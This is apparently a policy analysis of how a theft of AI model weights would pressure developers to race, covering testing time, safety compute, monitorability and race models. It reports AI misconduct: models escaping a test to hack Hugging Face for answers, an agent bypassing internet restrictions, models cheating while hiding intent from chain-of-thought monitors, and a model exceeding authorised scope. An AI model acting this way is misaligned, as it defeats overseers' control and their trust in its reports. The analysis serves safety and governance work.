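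The President has meanwhile carried out the merger, so OpenBrain has five times as much computing power as DeepCent. Security at SL4 to SL5 protects its weights. By February 2028, OpenBrain's model multiplies the pace of research by 200 and DeepCent's by 150, and American cyberattacks are slowing Chinese progress by 40%. OpenBrain has regained its lead about two months after losing it. It has a large advantage in chips, and its rival can't steal its weights, which were the two conditions that mattered most in the worked example. The countries later make a deal, and a small committee of humans remains in control.

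The authors wrote the racing ending first, based on what seemed most plausible to them. They then started from the same point and worked out what would most likely leave humans in control. They say slowing down is the better of the two choices but recommend neither ending as a plan. Success in the second ending also depends on a good deal of luck, since the safety researchers solve a very hard problem in a few months.

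### Four earlier thefts and leaks

Two leaks of AI weights are on record, and neither clearly led to a race. In two other cases, a leader did speed up after losing know-how other than AI weights.

Meta released its LLaMA models to approved researchers on February 24, 2023. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove some of the copies but didn't try to win back exclusive control. In July it published the weights of Llama 2 for anyone to download, and most businesses could use them for free. The leak may have made this decision easier, though Meta had a history of publishing its research and had already sent the first models to many outsiders. Although LLaMA was a good model, OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March, was well ahead of it, so Meta had no lead to regain. A company whose position depends on keeping its weights secret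 would have much more reason to race.

Mistral's leak was smaller. In late January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called miqu to Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Within days Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. The file was a compressed version of what he described as an old model, which Mistral had made by retraining Llama 2. Mensch responded with good humour, suggesting that the uploader might credit the company. On February 26 Mistral released a stronger model, Mistral Large, and kept its weights private. This was too soon after the leak for Mistral to have started the new model in response. Like the theft of an ageing model, the leak mattered little because the company already had something better.

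TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, is a better example of deliberate acceleration. Liang Mong-song, one of its senior researchers, left in 2009 and formally joined Samsung in 2011. TSMC sued him, alleging that he had passed on trade secrets, and in August 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court barred him from working for Samsung until the end of that year. By then Samsung had overtaken TSMC, mass-producing 14-nanometre chips before TSMC mass-produced its competing 16-nanometre chips.

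In 2014 TSMC began developing its next chip generation, at 10 nanometres, around the clock. About 400 engineers reportedly worked in three shifts, with higher pay at night. Apple split its 2015 iPhone processor between TSMC and Samsung, but gave TSMC the whole order in 2016. TSMC was clearly ahead of Samsung by the 7-nanometre generation in 2018.

It is unclear how much the night shifts contributed. The 2016 iPhone processor still used TSMC's 16-nanometre process, so the new generation didn't win back that order, and Samsung announced mass production at 10 nanometres slightly earlier than TSMC did. Any benefit took years to appear. Unlike a finished model, Liang's know-how was useful only to a company with its own chip factories and engineers. The case resembles restraint in one respect, since TSMC took Liang to court and answered Samsung mainly with better chips.

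The American hydrogen bomb is the best-known case of a government racing after a theft of secrets, though historians generally give news of the theft little or no part in President Truman's first decision. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, earlier than most American officials had expected. That test and pressure from the military and Congress had largely settled the matter by January 31, 1950, when Truman announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb at Los Alamos, had confessed in Britain a week earlier to spying for the Soviet Union, but few people in Washington knew this before the decision.

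Fuchs's confession mattered much more in March. Britain had announced his arrest in early February, and American officials knew that he had attended a conference on the hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos in 1946. A military memo later in February suggested that the Soviet Union might already be producing such a weapon. The Joint Chiefs of Staff asked for an all-out programme, and on March 10 Truman approved a plan that gave the bomb the highest urgency and called for preparations to produce it in quantity.

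The United States tested its first full-scale hydrogen device on November 1, 1952. The Soviet Union exploded a smaller bomb with some hydrogen fuel in August 1953, and its first bomb of the more powerful two-stage type in November 1955. The American lead in two-stage designs was therefore about three years. The successful American design dated from 1951, five years after Fuchs had left Los Alamos, so he couldn't have given it away. The hydrogen bomb information he had passed on was mostly about an earlier design that turned out not to work. This fits the condition that the thief must not get the next generation.

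A theft of model weights would leave less time than the theft of atomic secrets did. The Soviet Union had to build reactors and factories before it could use what Fuchs gave it, whereas a state with enough chips could run a stolen model almost at once. American planners in 1950 also knew little about what the Soviet Union had done with the secrets, and wrongly feared that it was level or ahead. A government that had just lost its best model would know similarly little about what the thief had done with it, and would probably also assume the worst.

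## How acceleration cuts into safety work and testing

Making models safer takes time, computing power and staff that a developer trying to regain its lead would like to use elsewhere. After a theft, it may test its next model for less time, take chips from safety research, choose designs that make the model faster but harder to monitor, or relax its conditions for release. The evidence for these effects comes from Gan's model, companies' published policies, and reports on how laboratories behaved in 2025 and 2026. As far as anyone knows, none of those laboratories had lost its model weights to theft.

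### Less time for testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its latest models. Some testers of o3, released that month, had less than a week, whereas testers of GPT-4 had six months before its release in 2023. One GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that testers found some of the model's dangerous abilities only two months into the work. The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. In August 2026 Shepparton News, an Australian newspaper, wrote that the company had significantly sped up its vetting of new models as competition intensified.

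OpenAI gave a more innocent explanation in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), saying that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and had built automated tests to keep up. A test that once took a team weeks may now run overnight, so shorter testing is not necessarily less thorough. The press reports also relied partly on unnamed sources. Still, competition very probably played some part, since a company with no rivals would have had little reason to give testers less than a week.

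Automated tests mostly check for failures that somebody has already thought of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on long tasks. The limited number of staff using it saw failures that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests based on those failures, and improved its monitoring before letting some of the staff use the model again. This is partly an argument for early internal use, because only real work exposed the problem. But the approach worked because few people had access and the company was willing to withdraw it. A leader relying on its newest model to outpace a thief would find it harder to limit or withdraw access.

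Some failures take much longer to notice. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, OpenAI models broke out of a cybersecurity test in July 2026, hacked Hugging Face to steal the answers, and were loose on the internet for several days before the company realised. Anthropic then checked its past tests and found that Claude models had broken into three organisations, in one case as early as April. A developer that allowed a week for testing would have released the model long before discovering such a problem.

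### Computing power taken from safety research

Gan's model, whose follower equation gave the earlier estimates of how fast a leader recovers, also includes safety research. A developer gradually builds up a stock of safety knowledge, S. The hazard is the monthly chance of a catastrophic failure or loss of control over AI, and Gan multiplies it by e^(−S). One unit of knowledge therefore cuts the hazard at a given capability by about 63%. Half of the learning needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half grows with the square root of the share of computing power that goes to safety:

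units learned per month = 0.086 × (0.5 + 0.5 × √(safety share / 5%))

At the normal safety share of 5%, this gives 0.086 units of safety knowledge a month. Suppose that after the theft the leader moves the whole 5% into capability research. Research then gets 55% of the computing power instead of 50%, which makes it about 5% faster, and the old capability gap reopens about three weeks sooner, after 7.5 months instead of 8.1. But safety knowledge grows half as fast. After eight months the leader has 0.34 units less than it would have had, so the hazard at a given capability is about 1.4 times (e^0.34) as high. Like the earlier recovery times, these figures come from applying Gan's equations at constant speeds and aren't Gan's own results.

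Safety research uses so few chips that reassigning them would hardly speed up the leader. Taking chips from customers would speed it up much more, but the leader would then reach each level of capability with fewer months of safety research behind it. The next table includes both effects. The right-hand column compares the hazard with that of a leader that changes nothing, when both have the capability that the unchanged leader reaches after 8.1 months. It counts only the effect of safety knowledge.

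| Research | Safety | Customers | Time until the old gap reopens | Relative hazard at the same capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 45% | 8.1 months | 1.00 |
| 55% | 0% | 45% | 7.5 months | 1.44 |
| 70% | 5% | 25% | 6.1 months | 1.11 |
| 75% | 0% | 25% | 5.8 months | 1.51 |
| 70% | 20% | 10% | 6.1 months | 0.83 |

In this model, acceleration doesn't have to reduce safety. With the division in the bottom row, the leader recovers two months sooner and is also safer than if it had not accelerated. But that division takes away more than three quarters of the computing power its customers use, which few companies would give up without public money.

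A leader that doubled its pace and kept its safety share at 5% would face a relative hazard of 1.42, almost the same as if it had cut that share to zero. Its safety researchers would have their usual resources but only half the time.

These results depend heavily on Gan's assumption that half of safety learning needs no dedicated chips. If all of it needed them, moving the 5% would double the hazard after eight months. If only a quarter did, the increase would be about 19%. Gan chose the 0.086 to match the AI Futures Project's judgement that a strict safety regime would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces danger.

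A shortfall in safety knowledge also lasts. Gan places three quarters of the total hazard in the second half of the capability scale, which a leader at full speed crosses in three months. A leader that neglected safety while recovering from a theft would enter that half less prepared. To make up the lost knowledge, it would have to quadruple its normal safety share for as long as that share had been zero.

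Developers also need chips to monitor their models at work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. Detectors check a model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more computing power. If the leader used all its research computing power for monitored models and their monitors, switching off the monitoring would leave 20% more for research, and the old gap would reopen after about 6.9 months. The real saving would be smaller, because much of that computing power goes to other work, such as updating a model's weights during training.

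### Designs that are harder to monitor

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors can read this "chain of thought" for signs of trouble. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that doesn't. A developer in a hurry might give up this advantage, because reasoning in words can slow a model down.

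Researchers have already built models that reason without words. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), a team that included researchers at Meta fed a model's internal numbers straight back into it without first turning them into text. The model was more accurate on some logic problems than with written reasoning and needed fewer steps, though it did worse on school mathematics. People can't read these numbers as they would read a sentence. In *AI 2027*, the company whose model is stolen adopts a more powerful version of this technique, and its research becomes much slower when it later returns to readable English. The size of that slowdown is a guess, but a company that had just lost its lead would be tempted to avoid even a fraction of it.

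Training can also make a model's readable reasoning misleading. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), OpenAI researchers penalised a model for writing that it meant to cheat on programming tasks. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but no longer wrote down its intention. A team short of time could easily conclude that the cheating had stopped. The researchers suggested that developers might have to accept somewhat less capable models so that their reasoning still reveals what they intend.

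A leader can restore safety work's share of computing power or lengthen its tests within days of deciding to. But if its model reasons in numbers that people can't read, making the reasoning readable again would probably require retraining. Giving up monitoring may therefore do more lasting damage than any of the cuts that save computing power.

### Clauses that let developers lower their safeguards

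METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, found that twelve companies had published policies for handling severe risks from their models by December 2025 (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). Nine of the policies included conditions for halting a release, and eight included conditions for halting development. A Californian law requires large developers to publish such a policy and comply with it, but the developers write the policies themselves and can revise them.

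Some policies allow a company to take fewer precautions if its rivals are careless, on the argument that its safeguards prevent less harm when criminals can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. A stolen model could provide that help, since the thief can remove the safeguards from its copy. The next table shows whether a thief's behaviour would probably meet the conditions in four versions of these policies.

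| Policy | Condition for doing less | Thief uses the copy in secret | Thief publishes the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Probably not | Probably |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other organisations do not adopt similar protocols | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| Anthropic, before February 2026 | Another actor passes a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and poses a serious risk to the world | Yes, if Anthropic finds out | Yes |
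| Anthropic, from February 2026 | Anthropic lacks a significant lead over a competitor | Depends on what counts as a lead | Depends on what counts as a lead |

Before relaxing its requirements under the clause, OpenAI promises to confirm that the risks have really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. The clause might not apply to an intelligence agency that ran a stolen copy in secret, because the agency would have released nothing and might not count as a frontier developer. That would change if OpenAI applied the clause to systems that a rival had developed but not released. The public acknowledgement would also be awkward if OpenAI were the victim and wanted to keep the theft quiet, because it would have to explain what had changed.

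The clause drew criticism when it appeared. Fortune (2025) named Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, in its account of the objections. In 2026, OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework alongside its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate legal compliance document. In August, OpenAI said it would revise the Preparedness Framework.

Google DeepMind's condition is vaguer. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it described some measures as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar protocols. A thief without safeguards wouldn't have done so, but other developers might have, and Google would decide whether to follow the framework. Google had replaced this version by the end of 2025, so its position may have changed.

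Anthropic's older policy was the best suited to a theft, because it didn't require the other actor to release anything. If a thief was running a stolen Claude model above one of the policy's danger thresholds, Anthropic could have lowered its own safeguards. If it did so, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own systems, and to press the American government to regulate.

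Anthropic had also committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them, but it withdrew that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Semafor reported at the time that, under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic reasoned that if one developer stopped to improve its safeguards while less careful ones carried on, the world might end up less safe.

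After a theft, Anthropic could argue that it no longer had a significant lead in capability and was free to carry on without adequate safeguards. But if it had far more chips than the thief, it could slow down a great deal without being overtaken, which is arguably a significant lead too. Anthropic would have to decide whether to measure its lead by capability or by how much it could slow down, at a time when it had strong reasons to choose capability. The theft might also make no difference, because an American competitor already level with Anthropic would have the same effect on its commitment to adequate safeguards.

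The argument that safeguards prevent less harm once a rival is careless applies only to the stolen model. The thief has no copy of the next one, so testing and protecting it prevents as much harm as before. A leader that wants to rush its next model through testing needs another justification, such as the danger of falling behind. Anthropic's lead condition provides such a justification, because it covers the development of new models as well as their release.

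### The pauses of 2026

Developers did slow down in 2026, but because their own models behaved dangerously, not because of a theft. OpenAI's first pauses followed the July attack on Hugging Face and evidence that its next model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had stopped some training for two weeks. A few days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its safeguards were good enough to carry on, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But by the end of August it had announced a partial pause too, in a post called *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

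OpenAI stopped again in September, after an agent in a training run got around the company's internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the pause covered all training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* puts the pause at 11 days. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

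| Developer | What it held back | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning (training by reward) for its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of this kind | Until August 28, from an undisclosed date |
| Anthropic | External cyber evaluations and some higher-risk training | Several weeks for the training |
| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days |
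| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | From October; OpenAI still gave it as an example of a model held back on November 18 |

The date for the largest run comes from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which also says the company had delayed parts of Astra's development and release.

OpenAI's two pauses of known length total 25 days. Several estimates from 2026 put the American lead over China at four to nine months, so the pauses equaled roughly a tenth to a fifth of the lead. If Stanford's AI Index was right that Chinese models had largely caught up, there was much less time to spare. In the worked example, a complete halt of 25 days before any theft would shrink the capability gap by about a tenth.

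A leader whose best model had just been stolen would have no lead left to use up. If it stopped all capability research for the first 25 days after the theft, the follower would move slightly ahead. The leader would catch up within about four days of restarting and regain its old lead after 9.1 months instead of 8.1. Against a follower with an eighth of the leader's computing power, catching up would take about two weeks, and regaining the old lead would take 15.5 months instead of 14.2. These estimates overstate how far OpenAI's pauses would have set it back, because the company stopped only part of its research.

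A month matters much more against a domestic competitor that is only weeks behind. Axios noted that OpenAI's decision might put it on a different release schedule from Anthropic's just as both companies were preparing to go public. More than a thousand employees of AI companies had signed an open letter in July arguing, as the Center for AI Safety describes it, that competition made it hard for any company or country to slow down alone.

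OpenAI paused anyway, which is evidence against the view that competition always overrides caution. It's weaker evidence about what a company would do after a theft. OpenAI had publicly lost control of its own models, and carrying on as before might have led regulators or customers to act against it. After a theft, the danger seems to come from the rival, and many people inside the company would see moving faster as the answer.

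The pauses also give some idea of how security hardening affects research. OpenAI used part of the time to cut its research computers off from the internet, isolate programs from one another, and reduce standing access. A developer whose model had been stolen would need to do much the same. OpenAI said this work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no overall figure. In mid-August, a significant number of its projects were still waiting to move to the new systems.

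### Safety work that speeds development

One counterargument is that safety work often speeds up development. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began partly as safety research, and it helped turn language models into products that people wanted to use. A model that cheats on its tasks is dangerous, and it also does poor research. OpenAI's September incident delayed its most capable models by 11 days, and the company abandoned the model involved. Better safety work beforehand might have saved more time than it took.

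Some safeguards also take almost no time. In September, the training run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. By November, OpenAI had a system that could halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. A leader in a race has no good reason to go without such a system.

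AI can also do some of the safety work. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, and already uses teams of its strongest models to look for ways out of its training environments. If better models speed up safety research as much as capability research, acceleration is less dangerous than in Gan's calibration, where safety researchers learn no faster as models improve.

Automation doesn't remove the conflict, though. If the leader doubles its pace, its safety researchers learn only half as much at each level of capability, however good their tools are, unless they also get more chips. They also have to trust the models that do the checking, and that trust is hardest to justify when the models are new and the company hasn't had time to test them.

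OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI hoped this documentation would eventually amount to a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument that engineers make before an aircraft flies. It acknowledged that such arguments would be hard to make as rigorous for AI, because each new level of capability brings new behaviour. By November it had introduced safety cases and said its new requirements were slowing its releases.

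Good results with one model may not carry over to the next. On September 1, OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, meaning the one that best kept to its instructions and limits. In tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack 56% of the time and Astra never did. Later that month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because, according to the Wall Street Journal, it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. A leader rebuilding its lead would also have a new model that resembled a well-tested one, and would be strongly tempted to assume that the old results still held.

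## Models of the race pressure a theft creates

A leader whose best model has been stolen will be more tempted to cut safety work if it expects the thief to race, and the thief's plans depend on what it expects the leader to do. Economists and AI researchers have built simple models of AI races to study these choices. None of the race models discussed here includes a theft. Applying one to a theft means changing an input and working out what follows, so the modellers aren't responsible for those results.

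A theft can change at least four inputs to these models, and not all of the changes increase the pressure to race. It narrows the gap between the leader and the thief, and it shows the thief exactly what the leader can do. If rivals expect more thefts, it lowers the value of coming first, because the winner might not keep its model to itself. It may also bring in a competitor that was too far behind to matter.

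### A leader's safety when its lead shrinks

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the simplest model. Several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, which is how fast it could develop the AI without precautions, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding a disaster that would leave every team with nothing.

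Enmity, e, is how much a team minds a rival winning. When e is 0, a team values a rival's victory as much as its own, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. If the winner's safety is s, the winner's expected payoff is s and a loser's is (1 − e) × s.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader wants as much safety as it can afford without losing. If it chooses s, the follower can win by choosing a level just below s − Δ. The follower therefore compares

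payoff from overtaking = s − Δ

payoff from losing = (1 − e) × s

Overtaking pays if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e) × s, which simplifies to e × s > Δ. The leader can therefore raise its safety only until e × s equals Δ:

leader's safety = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

At that point the follower chooses s − Δ and gains nothing by going lower, and the leader would lose by going higher, so neither wants to change. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates the original model and gives the same formula.

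With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety level is 0.6 and the risk of disaster is 40%. If the leader tried a safety level of 0.8, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.5. Its expected payoff would then be just under 0.5, which is better than the 0.4 it would get by losing. If a theft cuts the lead to 0.1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the risk of disaster doubles to 80%.

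| Leader's lead | Disaster risk, enmity 0.25 | Disaster risk, enmity 0.5 | Disaster risk, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the leader's lead still exceeds the enmity between competitors after a theft, the theft does not affect how much safety the leader maintains. Below that level, any further loss of lead reduces safety.

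The bottom row is hard to believe. Two evenly matched teams that barely mind losing to each other are still certain to cause a disaster, because in the model the highest score always wins and the tiniest cut in safety decides a close race. Real races involve luck, so a small cut would improve a team's chances only slightly, which makes the direction of the effect more credible than its size.

A theft of weights may also reduce Δ by less than it seems to. Capability here means the speed of development over the whole race, and depends on money, talent and chips as well as on the current model. In the earlier worked example, the thief caught up at once but could do its own research at only 13% of the leader's pace, so it would still be far behind in capability as defined here.

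In the derivation, the follower's enmity limits the leader's safety because the follower decides whether to overtake. This gives a small argument for restraint. If punishment raised the thief's enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the risk would rise from 80% to 87.5% with a lead of 0.1, and from 40% to 62.5% with a lead of 0.3. Avoiding extra hostility therefore matters less once most of the lead is gone.

### What rivals know about each other

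*Racing to the Precipice* reports, as a surprising result, that information about capabilities increases the danger. The effect can be calculated for two teams with an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. If neither team knows any capability, including its own, the payoffs above lead both to choose a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%. If both teams know both capabilities, the formula given by Bova and colleagues puts the average risk at 67%. The risk is higher because teams that know they are almost level cut their safety to almost nothing, and these close races are common enough to outweigh those in which a team with a comfortable lead can choose a higher safety level.

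A theft gives both sides information. The thief can test the leader's model as thoroughly as it likes, and a leader that discovers the theft knows that the thief has at least that model. On this reasoning, a theft would increase the danger in two ways, by making the race closer and by making both teams aware that it is closer.

However, neither side knows everything. The leader has to guess how many chips the thief has and what it has done with the copy. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, models competitors with different capabilities who choose how much to invest in safety while knowing only part of what their rivals can do. That situation is closer to the position after a theft than either complete ignorance or full information.

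### When a leader would let its rival catch up

Teams in the model above choose their safety once. Real developers can watch each other and change course, and *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) showed that this can reverse the effect of a close race. In its model, two firms decide at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete stop to full speed. A safety threshold rises at a constant rate, more slowly than a firm's capability does at full speed. Only when the more capable firm's model is above the threshold do both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

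Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour, racing and pacing. In racing, both firms always go at full speed. In pacing, the follower goes at full speed until it catches up, while the leader may slow down or stop to let it. Once the firms are level at the threshold, they advance as the threshold rises. The economists ask when each pattern is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm could do better by changing only its own behaviour.

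The answer depends on how dangerous racing is. They summarise the danger as an "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold worth exactly what it is worth in the model. It has two cutoffs:

lower cutoff = (1 − g) × (α − β)

upper cutoff = (1 − g) × α

Here g is the speed of the safety threshold as a fraction of full speed, α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. One of the paper's examples has g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, which gives cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. The right-hand column below applies these results to a leader that is on the threshold and has just lost part of its lead, assuming a constant hazard above the threshold.

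| Effective hazard | Which patterns are equilibria | What a smaller gap does |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing | Nothing, since the leader races anyway |
| 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing | May make the leader willing to slow down |
| Above 1 | Pacing | Nothing, since the leader slows down anyway |

In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, whether the leader should slow down depends on what its rival will do after catching up. The effective hazard is 0.9 and the leader is 0.1 ahead, where a firm at full speed covers one unit of capability per unit of time. Relative to the leader's initial profit, racing from the start is worth 0.345, while slowing down until the rival catches up and then racing is worth 0.340. The leader therefore won't slow down for a rival that is certain to race. But if the rival will pace itself once it has drawn level, their formulas put the value of slowing down at 0.370,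 so the leader is better off waiting.

A leader with a larger lead gives up more by waiting. If it is 0.5 ahead, slowing down is worth only 0.337, even if the rival would slow down later, so the leader races to keep its lead. It does so whenever the gap is above about 0.29. A theft that cut the gap from 0.5 to 0.1 would therefore make the leader willing to slow down, because it would have much less of a lead to protect.

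These numbers are not a forecast. If the unit of time is a year, the cutoff is about three and a half months of progress at full speed, but at the example's discount rate, a dollar of profit earned a year from now is worth only five cents today. The result also holds only near the safety threshold. When safety research is too far behind, the leader races regardless of the gap.

Trust is the bigger difficulty, because in the middle range both patterns are equilibria and the firms' expectations of each other determine which one they reach. A leader will slow down only if it expects the rival to do the same after catching up, and it may find that hard to believe of a rival that has just stolen its model. Impatience also makes pacing harder to sustain, and a government is impatient when it thinks it has only months to recover its lead.

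### A thief that works in secret

Fudenberg and Koh also consider what happens when a firm's newest models stay hidden for a fixed time before release. A firm that has promised to pace can then secretly go at full speed and build a lead before its rival notices. A longer delay allows a bigger lead, which makes cheating more tempting. If the hazard is high enough, pacing survives any delay, but if the hazard is in the middle range, pacing survives only when the delay is below a certain limit.

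For the same example, again with a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold, their formula gives a limit of 0.61, or about seven months if the unit is a year. With a hazard of 0.6, the limit is about one month. A state that ran a stolen model inside an intelligence agency could easily hide its progress for more than seven months, since it might never release anything.

Information makes the race safer here but more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model, because rivals here can respond to each other. If teams choose only once, learning that the race is close can only encourage them to cut safety. If they can watch each other and react, they can also use information to detect cheating, and the fear of starting a race can keep them from cheating.

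After a theft, one side would probably see more of the other's progress. A thief with a spy still in place would see the leader's new models early, while the leader might see nothing of the thief's. Fudenberg and Koh's model gives both firms the same delay, so its results don't cover this case directly. The thief would have the better opportunity to cheat, and a leader that knew this would have less reason to slow down. Hardening security would also hide the leader's progress.

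### A smaller prize or an extra competitor

In the models so far, the benefit of being ahead is fixed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses the capability scale and hazard from the earlier recovery estimates to estimate how strongly a commercial prize drives a race. In this paper's model, three equal laboratories each choose what share of their computing power goes to capability research, and a catastrophe at any of them would ruin all three.

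Gan asks how much a month's delay must reduce the total hazard before a laboratory accepts it. This minimum is the hurdle, and a high hurdle means fast development:

hurdle = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, and κ measures how much a month's head start improves a laboratory's odds of winning the prize. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5, the hurdle, which is the reduction a laboratory would need to accept a month's delay, is about 8.3%. The contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 percentage points of that. If a common rule set one pace for all three laboratories, the hurdle would be only 0.25%, because none could gain on the others.

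A theft could change N or π. The results in the next table are Gan's, although Gan didn't calculate them with theft in mind.

| Case | Computing power used for research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two laboratories | 11% | 53% |
| Three laboratories | 50% | 75% |
| Four laboratories | 95% | 81% |
| Three laboratories, with the prize share halved to 0.25 | 8.4% | 48.7% |
| Three laboratories that share every finding at once | 0.06% | 6% |

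In Gan's model, if a theft turns two serious competitors into three, the original two increase the share of their computing power used for research from 11% to 50%. This probably overstates the effect of a thief with few chips, since Gan gives every laboratory the same computing power. The increase is also partly a result of the table dividing a fixed total hazard among the laboratories, which makes each one care less about its own contribution as their number grows. If each laboratory instead adds its own fixed hazard, the total risk still rises in Gan's examples, but each laboratory's research share may not.

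Expecting a future theft, by contrast, reduces the pressure to race because it lowers the prize. Halving the prize's share of the industry's value, with all else equal, would cut research from 50% to 8.4%. This gives a rough idea of how much hardening against theft could encourage racing by restoring the prize.

Bova and colleagues found a similar effect in the older model when AI companies promise to donate part of any enormous profits, which reduces the difference between winning and losing. Suppose companies pledge half the prize to causes toward which their enmity is 0.2. In the theft example above, with a lead of 0.1, the formula lowers the effective enmity from 0.5 to 0.28, and the risk of disaster falls from 80% to 64%. A company that expects a thief to take half the value of its victory also has less to race for, but that half doesn't go to causes it might approve of.

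The bottom row of the table describes something like permanent, universal theft, in which every laboratory immediately has everyone else's findings, so nobody can get ahead and nobody hurries. A spy in the leading laboratory doesn't produce this result, because the findings go only to the thief. The leader loses its reason to hurry, but the thief keeps its own discoveries secret and can still get ahead.

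The size of these effects depends on Gan's assumptions. Gan chose κ so that the three laboratories would put half their computing power into research, and started from a 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed. The contest for the prize explains 91% of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule if Gan removes it from the model first, but 39% if Gan first makes each laboratory count all the danger it causes. With a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed, those figures fall to 69% and 20%. The contest adds to the risk in every version, but it is the larger cause in only some of them.

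### Rivals that are almost level

A theft would most likely leave two rivals nearly level, and these models differ on what happens then. Armstrong and colleagues find this the most dangerous position, while Fudenberg and Koh find that it can be the one in which a leader is most willing to slow down.

Gan's contest gives an answer in between. Pressure rises only slightly as the race gets closer, because luck and late switching by customers still leave a laboratory that is behind with a fair chance. A year's head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5, so a laboratory six months ahead of two level rivals has a 44% chance of the prize. If one rival steals its model and draws level, both have a 38% chance and the third laboratory has 24%. With Gan's baseline prize, each month the leader saves improves its odds of winning enough to raise its expected payoff by about 2.4% before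 the theft and about 2.5% afterwards. Gan's paper has no leader, so these figures come from applying its contest formula to unequal laboratories.

A leader whose rival has drawn level also has less power to make the world safer by itself. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on the more capable firm. A pause by a firm that is clearly ahead therefore reduces the danger until its rival catches up, but a pause by one of two level firms has no effect on the danger if the other keeps going.

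*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that the fear of coming second makes players race however large the catastrophe is, even though they would all share it. This could happen if a leader expects its rival to release an equally dangerous system a week later. The catastrophe is then about as likely whether or not the leader waits, so only the prize affects its decision. A theft makes that expectation more reasonable, because the rival has an equally capable model. Fudenberg and Koh instead find that a high enough hazard rules out constant racing, partly because a leader can make itself safer by pausing briefly.

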